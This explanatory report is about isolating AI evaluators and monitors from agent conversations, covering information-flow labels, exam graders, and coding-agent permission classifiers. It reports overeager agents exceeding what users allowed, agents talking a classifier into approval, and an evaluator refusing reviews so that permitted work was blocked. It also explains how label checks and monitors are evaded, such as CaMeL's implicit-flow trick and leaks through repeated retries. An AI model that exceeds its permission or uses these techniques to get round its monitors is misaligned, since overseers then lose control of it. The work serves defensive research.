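The summary is an explicit flow, because its text comes from the chat. In an implicit flow, the data determines whether something happens. If the software marks an essay for a second reading whenever the chat contains the word "hospital", the mark reveals the illness without copying any text from the chat. To catch this, a tracker keeps a program-counter label for the decisions that led to the current step and joins it to everything the step produces.

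An assistant can also reveal a secret by what it declines to change. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which someone shares a page of genuine and invented personal records with an assistant and asks it to clean up the page. The entries the assistant refuses to delete are the genuine ones.

### The branch that never runs

A similar omission defeats the tracker in CaMeL, the system in which a privileged model writes a program and an interpreter follows the data through it. Garby and colleagues describe an agent that manages a bank account with a secret balance. CaMeL blocks a program that emails an outsider if the balance exceeds a threshold, because the decision to send depends on the secret. But a program can make the same decision using two extra variables, "tmp" and "rich", which both start as true and public.

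| Step | Balance above the threshold | Balance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above the threshold, set tmp to false | tmp is false and secret | Skipped: tmp is still true and public |
| If tmp is true, set rich to false | Skipped: rich is still true and public | rich is false and public |
| If rich is true, send the email | Email sent | No email |

CaMeL updates a variable's label only when it runs an assignment to that variable. When the balance is high, CaMeL skips the assignment to "rich", so the variable's label stays public even though its value depends on the secret balance. The final check allows the email because all the data is labelled public. In the 1970s, Fenton described this trick and Denning rewrote it as ordinary code.

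One run reveals one bit, but CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and each new attempt starts without the labels from the last. Garby and colleagues point out that repeated runs could therefore reveal a whole secret bit by bit. For example, twenty yes-or-no answers would be enough to find a balance below a million pounds to the nearest pound.

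An attacker would have trouble getting CaMeL to run this odd program, because the model that writes the code never reads untrusted text. Garby and colleagues also found a flaw that seems easier to trigger by accident. When a program inserts an untrusted value into fixed text, CaMeL treats the value as trusted.

The LLMbda language stops a run when a decision based on a secret is about to change a conversation still labelled public. Stopping can reveal one bit of information, a leak that the language's non-interference theorem allows. To avoid repeated leaks, the LLMbda agent tests its code on made-up data until it works, and only then runs it on real data.

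*SPA* describes a different solution. Before anything runs, its software checks both branches of every condition under the label of the data that determines which one runs. A plan also cannot use a value outside the branch that set it, so SPA plans cannot express the program in the table.

### Why labels pile up in a conversation

In an ordinary program, a tracker can determine that a total depends on the price and the tax but not on the customer's address. It can't rule out dependencies this way in a language model, because any token in the context may affect any token the model writes. The safe rule is to label each reply with the join of all the labels in the context. Costa and colleagues include even the labels on the descriptions of tools the model may use.

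Under this rule, labels only accumulate. If the help-desk assistant has read one private message and someone then asks for the closing date, its answer is labelled private, even though the date is on the programme's website. Researchers call this label creep. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading more material can tighten a conversation's label but never loosen it. With r possible readers and t levels of trust, the label can tighten at most r + t − 1 times. With five readers and two levels of trust, the limit is six. After six tightenings, nobody may read the conversation's output and no important action may depend on it.

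The simplest way to lower the label is to start a fresh context. A new instance that receives only the rubric and one essay has only their labels, so nobody has to judge which sentences of the chat were harmless. Asking the old instance to ignore the chat, or to write a summary without private details, doesn't lower the label because the chat could still affect its output.

The decision to clear a conversation can also carry information. If a program clears one because of something private, LLMbda labels the empty conversation private.

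Costa and colleagues mention a less drastic method: software estimates which messages influenced a reply, then regenerates the reply from only those messages. The new reply can have a looser label and is about as useful as the original. However, the choice of messages may depend on the ones left out, which could allow an implicit flow from them to the new reply.

### How FIDES limits the spread of labels

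Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that slows label creep. Every value has a secrecy label and an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted. When a tool returns something that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, as Willison's controller does. The planning model sees everything else directly.

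The decision to use a tool and the data passed to the tool can then have different labels. For example, a policy can require that only trusted data determine whether to send a message and to whom, but allow untrusted text in the message body.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from the hidden text. Suppose a user asks for a calendar entry if any of three emails proposes a meeting. The planning model has a quarantined model answer yes or no, and reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which goes to the calendar without the planning model reading it.

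FIDES also records the type of each answer in its label. A policy can then let an untrusted yes or no affect an important action because it carries at most one bit of information. The same exception can release secret data, so a policy that accepted any yes-or-no value would let the hardship field reach the scorer. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether such a value was an intended exception or a leak. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their tests because few of the tasks needed them.

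FIDES has a proof of explicit secrecy, a weaker property than non-interference. Explicit secrecy means that, for any fixed sequence of steps, changing the secret data cannot change the public results. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of steps or from its timing, and it assumes the model always gives the same reply to the same input. Costa and colleagues chose this property because full non-interference would in effect ban an agent from writing anything public once it had read anything secret.

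They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without any attacks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

By the paper's own count, which excludes cases the benchmark misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 against FIDES without checks. With checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provided the security, and the variables recovered some of the lost usefulness, about 8 percentage points on average. Travel was the exception, because most of its tools are allowed to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning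 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A developer doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use, and an attack through a field wrongly marked as trusted would pass every check.

### Labels that last from one request to the next

Labels have to outlast the conversation if an agent keeps results for later. *SPA* gives the example of an agent that saves an invoice's details on Monday and is asked to pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker wrote the account number on the invoice, the number is still untrusted on Tuesday.

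SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description of what it represents. The planning model sees only the description. It writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and the software checks every possible path through that plan. A stored value keeps its label when a step retrieves it. If the check rejects a plan, SPA abandons the request without telling the planning model why, so rejections cannot leak information through retries, as they can in CaMeL. When output shown to the user would include forbidden items, SPA blacks them out instead of rejecting the whole plan.

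This check gives a guarantee if developers set the labels and the tools' policies correctly, but it also rejects much ordinary work. On AgentDojo, the label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version that splits each task over two to five requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the lost tasks needed to use untrusted data in an action that allowed only trusted data. When an earlier request had stored a result that a later plan needed, the plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time.

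The labels had few attacks left to stop in these tests, because planning in advance had already reduced the attack success rate to 0.4% on the ordinary tasks and 0.3% on the split tasks. Adding labels lowered these rates to zero and 0.2%. The remaining 0.2% was two runs, and in both the benchmark recorded a success although SPA had rejected the plan. *SPA* acknowledges that the attack used was a weak test of stored data. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests partly because current models ignore its planted instructions even without a defence.

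### Recovering from a refusal

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a conversation's label is too restrictive for an action, reading more cannot make the action permissible. A refusal could therefore leave an agent stuck, so their system, APPA, reports what would make the action permissible. An authorised person or program can approve that exact call, or registered software can remove the sensitive parts of the data. Some refusals have simpler causes, such as the agent skipping a required earlier step.

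The agent can also avoid tightening its label by reading risky material in a disposable copy of the conversation, called a child branch. For example, an applicant might upload a hospital letter to support her request for an extension. A child branch reads the letter and returns a number of days from 0 to 30, and APPA then discards the branch, so the letter never enters the assistant's context. The child starts with the assistant's label as well as its text. Otherwise, the assistant could remove the label from private data by copying the data into a child.

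Like other typed values, the answer can be false, and passing the format check doesn't make it trusted or public. The developer has to decide in advance that answers of this form may have a looser label. If a child has already sent an email, discarding the child doesn't undo that.

APPA checks each tool call against the label the conversation would have afterwards. One of the test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A monitor that checked only the current label would approve the call and detect the confidential data only after the email was sent.

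The proofs guarantee that no call breaks a release rule without an approval for that exact call, and that an approval cannot be reused. Kravchenko and colleagues state that this is not general non-interference, because approvals let information out deliberately. The guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of the tools.

In tests of APPA with three models, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, which included both attacked and ordinary runs. The agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks on one benchmark and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, which has longer office tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without the suggested remedies. Two agents that used FIDES's methods completed 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks, and 26% to 35% of their runs ended in a successful attack. The comparison is unfair to FIDES because the policies that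 Kravchenko and colleagues wrote for it lacked several rules that the tasks tested, such as exactly who may receive a document. Bench-Corp also has only 20 task designs, which the agents repeated many times.

### Estimating influence by meaning

Strict labels block a summary whether or not it reveals anything. A system can instead judge the content, but that judgment is an estimate. FlowSeal, a defence by Shim and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It labels private records by their owner, and ordinary software checks every attempt to write or share something. A separate model, which never sees the conversation, then judges whether the proposed text reveals a protected record. An attacker cannot talk the agent out of running the check, though the check can still make mistakes. Against an attacker who disguised a request for private information as joint work on a document, FlowSeal cut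 the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that relies on estimates throughout. NeuroTaint examines an agent's log after the work is done and looks for sources that influenced each sensitive action. It searches the action's text for a unique marker it had added to the source, then for shared wording, and then for similarity in meaning to the whole source and to each passage. If it finds no match, it prompts a model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action had the source contained something neutral. This last test can detect an implicit flow, but the result is a model's estimate. NeuroTaint also keeps its records between sessions, so it can trace an action to something the agent stored days earlier.

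Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contain a real flow from source to sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of the 13 misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from storage. In the other three, the source had affected the agent's choice of action without leaving clear traces in the text.

A version of FIDES found 108 flows, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms, but these results are weak evidence about how well labels work. It flagged nothing on four of the benchmark's 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses and suggests a problem with how it was connected. Many of the false alarms were cases where influence was possible but did not occur, which a strict label system is supposed to block.

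The scholarship programme could use NeuroTaint to search last year's logs for scores affected by the chat, though it cannot stop a chat from reaching the scorer. Suppose the chat had influenced 10 of 1,000 scores, and NeuroTaint performed as well as it did on the benchmark. It would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 79 of the other 990, so the committee would have to recheck nearly 90 essays to correct about nine scores.

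## How do working systems separate the evaluator from the conversation?

Developers can decide beforehand which text each instance receives, so that they don't have to trace influence through a conversation. Challen and Zilles's chat-based exam and Claude Code's auto mode both work this way. In both, the evaluator reads at least part of the conversation and sends something back. The exam's designers limit what the interviewer reads to keep the rubric secret, while Claude Code's designers limit what the evaluator reads because the conversation could mislead it.

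### One turn of the exam

Challen and Zilles run the interviewer and the evaluator on the same model, GPT-5.2, and give them different contexts.

| | Interviewer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The conversation, the topic's title and general goal, and the evaluator's guidance | The conversation, the rubric, the reference answers, and its own marks from earlier turns |
| May send | Messages to the student | Guidance to the interviewer, and a grade with reasons at the end |
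| Gets back | The student's reply and new guidance | The rest of the conversation |

Suppose the student has to explain the Turing test. One rubric criterion covers the set-up, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine.

1. The student writes that a person chats with a computer and tries to work out whether it is human.
2. The evaluator receives the whole conversation, compares it with the rubric, and marks the criterion as partially met because the answer leaves out the human participant.
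3. The evaluator writes guidance for the interviewer, such as "ask the student to elaborate".
4. The interviewer, which has the guidance but not the rubric, writes the next question.

If the student now mentions the human participant without being asked a more specific question, the evaluator can raise the mark to fully met. Once the student has met every criterion, or further questions seem unlikely to help, the evaluator tells the interviewer to change topic. The software saves the marks and guidance from every turn so an instructor can check how a grade was reached.

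Challen and Zilles split the two roles partly for secrecy and partly because they think a single instance will hold a natural conversation and track a rubric badly if it has to do both at once.

The split keeps the interviewer from seeing the rubric, which lists the points that earn credit, but it can't hide common knowledge. GPT-5.2 learned about the Turing test in training, so only the interviewer's instructions stop it from explaining the test to a student who asks.

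### Simulated students and an invented topic

Challen and Zilles tested the exam on 11 simulated students before it was used in a classroom. Each was an instance of GPT-4o prompted with what the student knew and how they behaved. Five were honest. Four of these each knew enough for one of the four grades (excellent, satisfactory, needs improvement and unsatisfactory), and the fifth knew everything but revealed it gradually. The other six knew nothing and tried to get a good grade anyway, for example by asking for the answer and repeating it, making up facts, or imitating the system's instructions.

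Real topics don't work well for such a test because a model playing a student who has never heard of the Turing test may still give correct details that it learned in training. Challen and Zilles therefore invented the Korvath Procedure, a method for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself, with components, measurements and a pass condition. Each simulated student had only the details in its prompt.

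All 11 received the intended grades, and their conversations passed all 619 automated checks. These looked for problems such as reference phrases in the interviewer's messages, criteria marked as met without evidence, and topics the exam had skipped. However, Challen and Zilles kept revising the system until it behaved as they wanted, so the perfect result doesn't predict how it would handle new kinds of student. The invented topic, the Korvath Procedure, also made leaks less likely than in a real exam, since the interviewer had learned nothing about it in training that it could reveal.

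The simulated students remained useful after the launch. Partway through the semester, Challen and Zilles changed the rule for ending a conversation and found that some of the weaker simulated students were now getting the wrong grades. They fixed the fault before real students used the new version.

### What the classroom audit found

The exam ran in spring 2026 in an AI literacy course with 11 students, who completed 41 attempts at three assignments. The assignments were voluntary and didn't count towards course grades. The median conversation lasted between 19 and 30 minutes, depending on the assignment, and the median attempt cost $0.27.

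After the semester, Challen and Zilles had another model, Claude Fable 5, grade the finished transcripts without seeing the original grades. Its grade matched the original in 35% of cases and was within one grade in 80%. The live evaluator had given the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, while Fable 5 gave it to two.

The choice of model explains little of this gap. When GPT-5.2 graded the finished transcripts, it agreed with Fable 5 in 65% of cases but with the live grades, which GPT-5.2 also produced, in only about a third. The live evaluator built each grade from marks it recorded turn by turn, and it often gave full credit for points that the interviewer's specific questions drew out. A grader that reads the whole transcript at the end can more easily see who introduced each idea.

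The audit can't show which grades were right. Challen and Zilles each graded the same ten transcripts and gave the same grade on six. One was lenient and the other strict, and the live grades fell between theirs, closer to the lenient grader's.

### How the rubric leaked through the guidance

To investigate the leniency, Challen and Zilles added a simulated student who knew everything but gave only one fact in answer to each question. Under the rubric, such a student should get "satisfactory" at best. The live system awarded "excellent" and marked every criterion as fully met.

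The evaluator caused this itself when it put terms from the reference answers into its guidance to get more out of a terse student. The interviewer worked those terms into its questions, the student responded to them, and the evaluator gave the student credit. The leak revealed part of the rubric and also corrupted the grade, because the evaluator counted its own words as evidence of what the student knew. When a grader read the finished transcript instead, the grade fell to "needs improvement".

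The interviewer was never supposed to receive reference material, but the guidance is free text, so its format can't enforce that rule. The limits that apply to short typed messages don't help either. A stricter gateway could accept only a few fixed instructions, such as "ask for more detail", "challenge the argument" and "move on". The interviewer could still respond to what the student wrote, because it reads the conversation, but the evaluator could no longer direct it to a particular gap.

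Students also saw their grade and feedback as soon as they finished each attempt, and they could repeat the assignments as often as they liked. That suits practice, but in a graded exam a student could use one attempt to learn the rubric for the next. The course's end-of-semester pilot, a supervised exam on locked-down computers, allowed only one attempt.

Challen and Zilles plan to use the live marks only to steer the conversation. A second reading of the complete transcript will set the final grade, and if the two disagree, the attempt will go to an instructor. Information will then pass only from the conversation to the final grader, as in the New York University exam that Ipeirotis and Rizakos describe.

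In that exam, keeping the graders out of the conversation did not make them consistent. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 first scored each transcript separately, and in the first of the exam's two semesters, all three gave the same mark on only 29% of criteria. Each model then read the other two models' marks and reasons and could revise its own, so the final marks were no longer independent. Full agreement rose to 74%, and in the second semester it rose from 49% to 86%. Ipeirotis and Rizakos interpret this as real persuasion, because the models cited the transcript when they changed their marks, but they can't rule out that the models simply converged.

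### What Claude Code's evaluator reads

Claude Code is an agent that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. In auto mode, a separate evaluator, which Anthropic calls the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to *Permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's product documentation, the software first applies any fixed rules the user has set, then allows most actions that only read data or edit files in the working folder without review. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.

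| Part | Reads | May send | Gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The user's messages, its own earlier text, and the results of its actions | Replies to the user and proposed actions | Results of approved actions, or a refusal with a reason |
| Classifier | The user's messages, the agent's actions (except simple lookups), and the project's instruction file | A decision to allow or block, with a reason | The agent's next proposed action |
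| Injection probe | The results of actions, such as web pages and files | A warning to the agent | Nothing |

The classifier doesn't see the agent's prose, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user had already approved something. It doesn't see the results of actions either, because planted instructions usually arrive in the web pages and files the agent reads. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs this material. If the agent tries to send passwords to an outside address that the user never mentioned, the action is unauthorised whatever the agent has read. But if the agent cancels a computing job that the user didn't name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

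Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. When it could read the agent's prose and the results of its actions, it did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds its permission. When it could read only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic did not publish figures for this comparison.

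Since then, Anthropic has given the classifier a few more facts. Before a command runs that could discard unsaved changes to a project, ordinary software checks whether there are any and reports the answer to the classifier. The classifier also receives information on whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. Anthropic added facts of this kind after Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, tried synthetic attacks on the system. The classifier's miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. As with the typed values in other gateways, the classifier gets a specific fact without the untrusted text around it.

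The agent and the classifier share one input, the project's instruction file. Anthropic recommends putting rules such as "never force push", which forbids overwriting a project's shared history, in this file because one sentence then guides both instances. A mistake in the file can also mislead both. The classifier ignores approval settings stored in the project folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own permissions.

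The documentation describes removing results only for requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews the actions instead, and the server's reviewer may not read exactly the same material.

### How authority and refusals cross the boundary

An agent in Claude Code can delegate work to another instance, called a subagent. In the subagent's context, the first agent's instructions appear where the user's messages would, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the subagent starts, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. The classifier also reviews the subagent's work after the subagent finishes. If the classifier finds a problem, the first agent still receives the subagent's report, but with a warning attached.

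A user's instructions can also limit what the classifier approves. If a user tells the agent not to publish changes, the classifier blocks publishing until the user lifts the restriction. The classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that the message containing it may be removed when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

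The agent originally received an explanation with each refusal, but in most sessions it now receives only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Unlike the exam's guidance, the full set of default rules can be printed by any user, so refusals can reveal little that is secret. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user, which limits how many variations on a blocked action the agent can propose to the classifier.

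### Error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons before it decides. Anthropic tested the version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older than Sonnet 5, the current default for Claude Code's own requests.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data thefts missed |
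|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10,000 real actions | 52 real actions | 1,000 generated actions |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears most false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The 17% figure is the least certain of those for the complete system because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

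In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up some proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier had access to the user's messages throughout, but it was hard to work out how much a vague request permits.

### Compared with human approval

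Whether these error rates are acceptable depends partly on how well people do the same job. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, the software replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%).

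The classifier caught 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers caught only six that the classifier had allowed. In the remaining cases, both caught the command (137) or both let it through (110). The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that routine approval by people is a weak safeguard. The test may exaggerate the difference between people and the classifier, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the test did not cover the classifier's known weakness, which is deciding whether a vague request authorizes an action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

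Data from ordinary use suggests the same. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### A reviewer that reads more

OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex, its programming agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the results of the agent's actions. It can also look things up without changing anything, but it doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. When the reviewer refuses, the agent receives the reviewer's explanation and an order not to pursue the same result by another route.

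OpenAI separated the reviewer mainly because the two instances have different jobs. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval check as one more obstacle. Their reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of real traffic and blocked 90.3% of generated overeager actions. These figures don't show whether OpenAI's choice of inputs is better or worse than Anthropic's, because the two companies used different tests.

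Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. With automatic review on, none succeeded against the three Claude models, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Most of this difference comes from the agents rather than the reviewers. Without review, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop, and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's reviewer therefore seems to have stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

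An independent test found much higher error rates on ambiguous requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave three agents 128 tasks, such as deleting old files, without always specifying whose files they could delete. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 inside it. Its verdicts also varied between runs, with 10 and 16 wrong approvals when it judged the same 24 actions twice more.

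The evaluators could hardly have known that most of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products were forbidden, because 132 of them broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then stated the permitted scope in a sentence added to each request and submitted the same actions again.

| Evaluator | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
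|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The products' rates are not directly comparable because each evaluator judged its own agent's actions, but within each product, one sentence from the user reduced both kinds of error. Across a wider set of models, adding the results of earlier actions reduced wrong approvals only when the scope was explicit. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action, so the evaluators had none to catch.

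A clear rule doesn't help if the evaluator gives other factors more weight. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as Claude Code's classifier. Wrong approvals fell from 10 of 24 to one because the model refused every request for a second-stage review, and the software treats a missing verdict as a block. In a separate set of tasks, Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23. Blocking by default is safer for an agent than allowing by default, but it can make a broken evaluator look strict.

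### Keeping applicant help apart from scoring

The scholarship programme needs an isolated arrangement, and published examples are hard to find. The closest is in Hirevue's *AI Readiness Guide*, which lists the components of the company's hiring software. One product uses Claude models to chat with candidates and help them find jobs. Another scores interviews with a smaller language model, whose output goes into a statistical formula. Hirevue says the interview-scoring models read only the transcript of the candidate's answers, which would exclude anything the candidate typed into the chat.

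Hirevue's guide doesn't cover what happens to the chat afterwards. Recruiters make the final decision, and they can consult application materials and other information alongside the score. If that includes the chat, a candidate's remark about an illness could affect the decision without reaching the scoring model. The scholarship programme has the same weakness if committee members can open the help desk's records.

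Outsiders find such systems hard to check because little detail about them is public. In the UK, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* sets out a government commitment to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions with public impact. A record for a grant scheme would be most useful if it listed every item in the scorer's input and everyone who can read the applicant's chat. The scholarship programme could do this in two lines, one stating that the scorer receives the rubric and one essay, and the other that only the help desk can read the chat.

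## What does an evaluator miss when material is withheld from it?

A scorer that receives only the rubric and one essay can't be swayed by the help-desk chat, but it also can't use anything in the chat that a fair score depends on. Designers who withhold material from an evaluator therefore need to know which evidence it requires.

### Why a better model can't recover missing evidence

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people have marked the errors. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second storey to a house. The system found three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. An evaluator that read only this reply checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When the same evaluator also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them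 gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The reply would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned cost. An evaluator that reads only the reply can't tell whether they did, because the reply is the same in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, the evaluator's verdicts will be right half the time on average, however capable it is.

The data-processing inequality is the general form of this limit. Let T be the truth about whether the work contains an error, X the text the evaluator reads, and V its verdict. If the truth can affect the verdict only through that text, then:

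I(T; V) ≤ I(T; X)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another. The verdict can't carry more information about the truth than the evaluator's input does. In the house example, X is identical in both situations, so I(T; X) is zero and the verdict carries no information about the truth, even with longer reasoning or repeated votes.

A model's general knowledge can help it use its input better. For instance, it might predict that passages about building costs probably include a price, but it would make the same prediction whatever these particular passages contained.

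Non-interference requires that nothing in the chat affect the score, not even a relevant fact.

### Blind and informed evaluators

Kumar and colleagues compared two versions of the same evaluator on seven public benchmarks. The blind version read a piece of work without the material the work had to be consistent with, and the informed version read both.

| Benchmark | Work to evaluate | Material withheld from the blind evaluator |
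|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries based on sources | The sources |
| LLM-AggreFact | Factual claims | The document that should support them |
| FRANK | News summaries | The article |
| HaluEval | Answers, dialogue and summaries | The supporting facts or document |
| WMT-MQM | Translations | The original sentence |
| IFEval | Responses to detailed instructions | The instructions |
| GSM8K | Solutions to arithmetic problems | The problem |

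Three models judged 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact with and without the source documents. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty claims that a model flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

Using a stronger model did not compensate for withholding the sources. On RAGTruth, Claude Opus 4.8 reached an F1 of 0.217 without the sources, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.336 with them, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much. Newer models might guess better, but they still could not check an answer against sources they don't have.

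Blind evaluators often found fault where there was none. On FRANK, the blind evaluator flagged 80% of the correct sentences, while the informed one flagged 31%. The blind evaluator also caught more of the real errors, 93% compared with 84%. A scorer that lacks evidence may therefore be unfairly harsh, even if it rarely overlooks a weak essay.

The extra material helped most when the evidence of an error lay outside the work being evaluated. It helped little with HaluEval's long documents, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.689 to 0.700. In translations from English into German and Russian, showing the evaluator the original sentence reduced the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the original drew the evaluator's attention to meaning and away from other faults.

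All three authors work for Hosho, a company with a commercial interest in how people build evaluators. DevOps Actions' *Hosho Prompt Reviewer* (2026) lists a Hosho tool that automatically reviews the instructions developers write for agents. The main comparisons are still fairly convincing because they use public data in which other people had labelled the errors.

The theory behind the study did less well. Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions before each round of experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set. Most of the numerical predictions failed, but the predicted gap between blind and informed evaluators mostly held up. Outsiders can't confirm when the predictions were made, because the team kept the records in a private repository.

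### Acting on a blind evaluator's feedback

In a guided arrangement, a poorly informed evaluator can damage the work as well as misjudge it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, whose instructions set constraints such as a maximum length or a required keyword. An evaluator reported faults in 1,080 responses, the models that wrote the responses revised them, and a program checked the constraints.

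| What the writing model received | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (original responses) | 84% |
| A blind evaluator's report | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| An informed evaluator's report | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed constraints | 90% |

The blind evaluator's reports led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331 broken constraints, the evaluator had wrongly flagged 185. The other 146 were broken by edits aimed at something else. In a smaller test with repeated feedback, the share of satisfied constraints fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

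The blind evaluator's task in this test was unusually hard because it saw neither the user's request nor the constraints. In a follow-up, it saw the request with the constraints removed, and its feedback still lowered the share of constraints satisfied by 8 percentage points.

Blind feedback was not always worse than a bare request to revise. On HaluEval questions, blind feedback reduced correct answers from 77% to 73%, but the bare request reduced them to 74%, so most of the damage may have come from revising at all. On arithmetic, the bare request did much more harm, reducing correct solutions from 88% to 69%, compared with 85% after blind feedback. A model can check its work against an instruction by rereading the instruction, but a finished calculation gives it nothing new to consult, which may explain why the model changed so many correct solutions.

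### How much material is enough

An informed evaluator doesn't necessarily need the whole document. For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the evaluator only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the threshold set for it. The experiment ran only once, with one evaluator, and used a small model to match the evaluator's complaints to the marked errors.

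Irrelevant material can be worse than none. The evaluator raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 20.9 with the source for a different answer, and 7.5 with the right source.

Even correct material can mislead an evaluator. On FRANK, giving the evaluator a good human-written summary alongside the article raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. A news article has many acceptable summaries, and the evaluator apparently treated anything missing from this one as unsupported. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer improved the evaluator's judgement. Scholarship essays are more like summaries, since many different ones can be good, so showing the scorer a past winning essay could count against applicants who wrote about something else.

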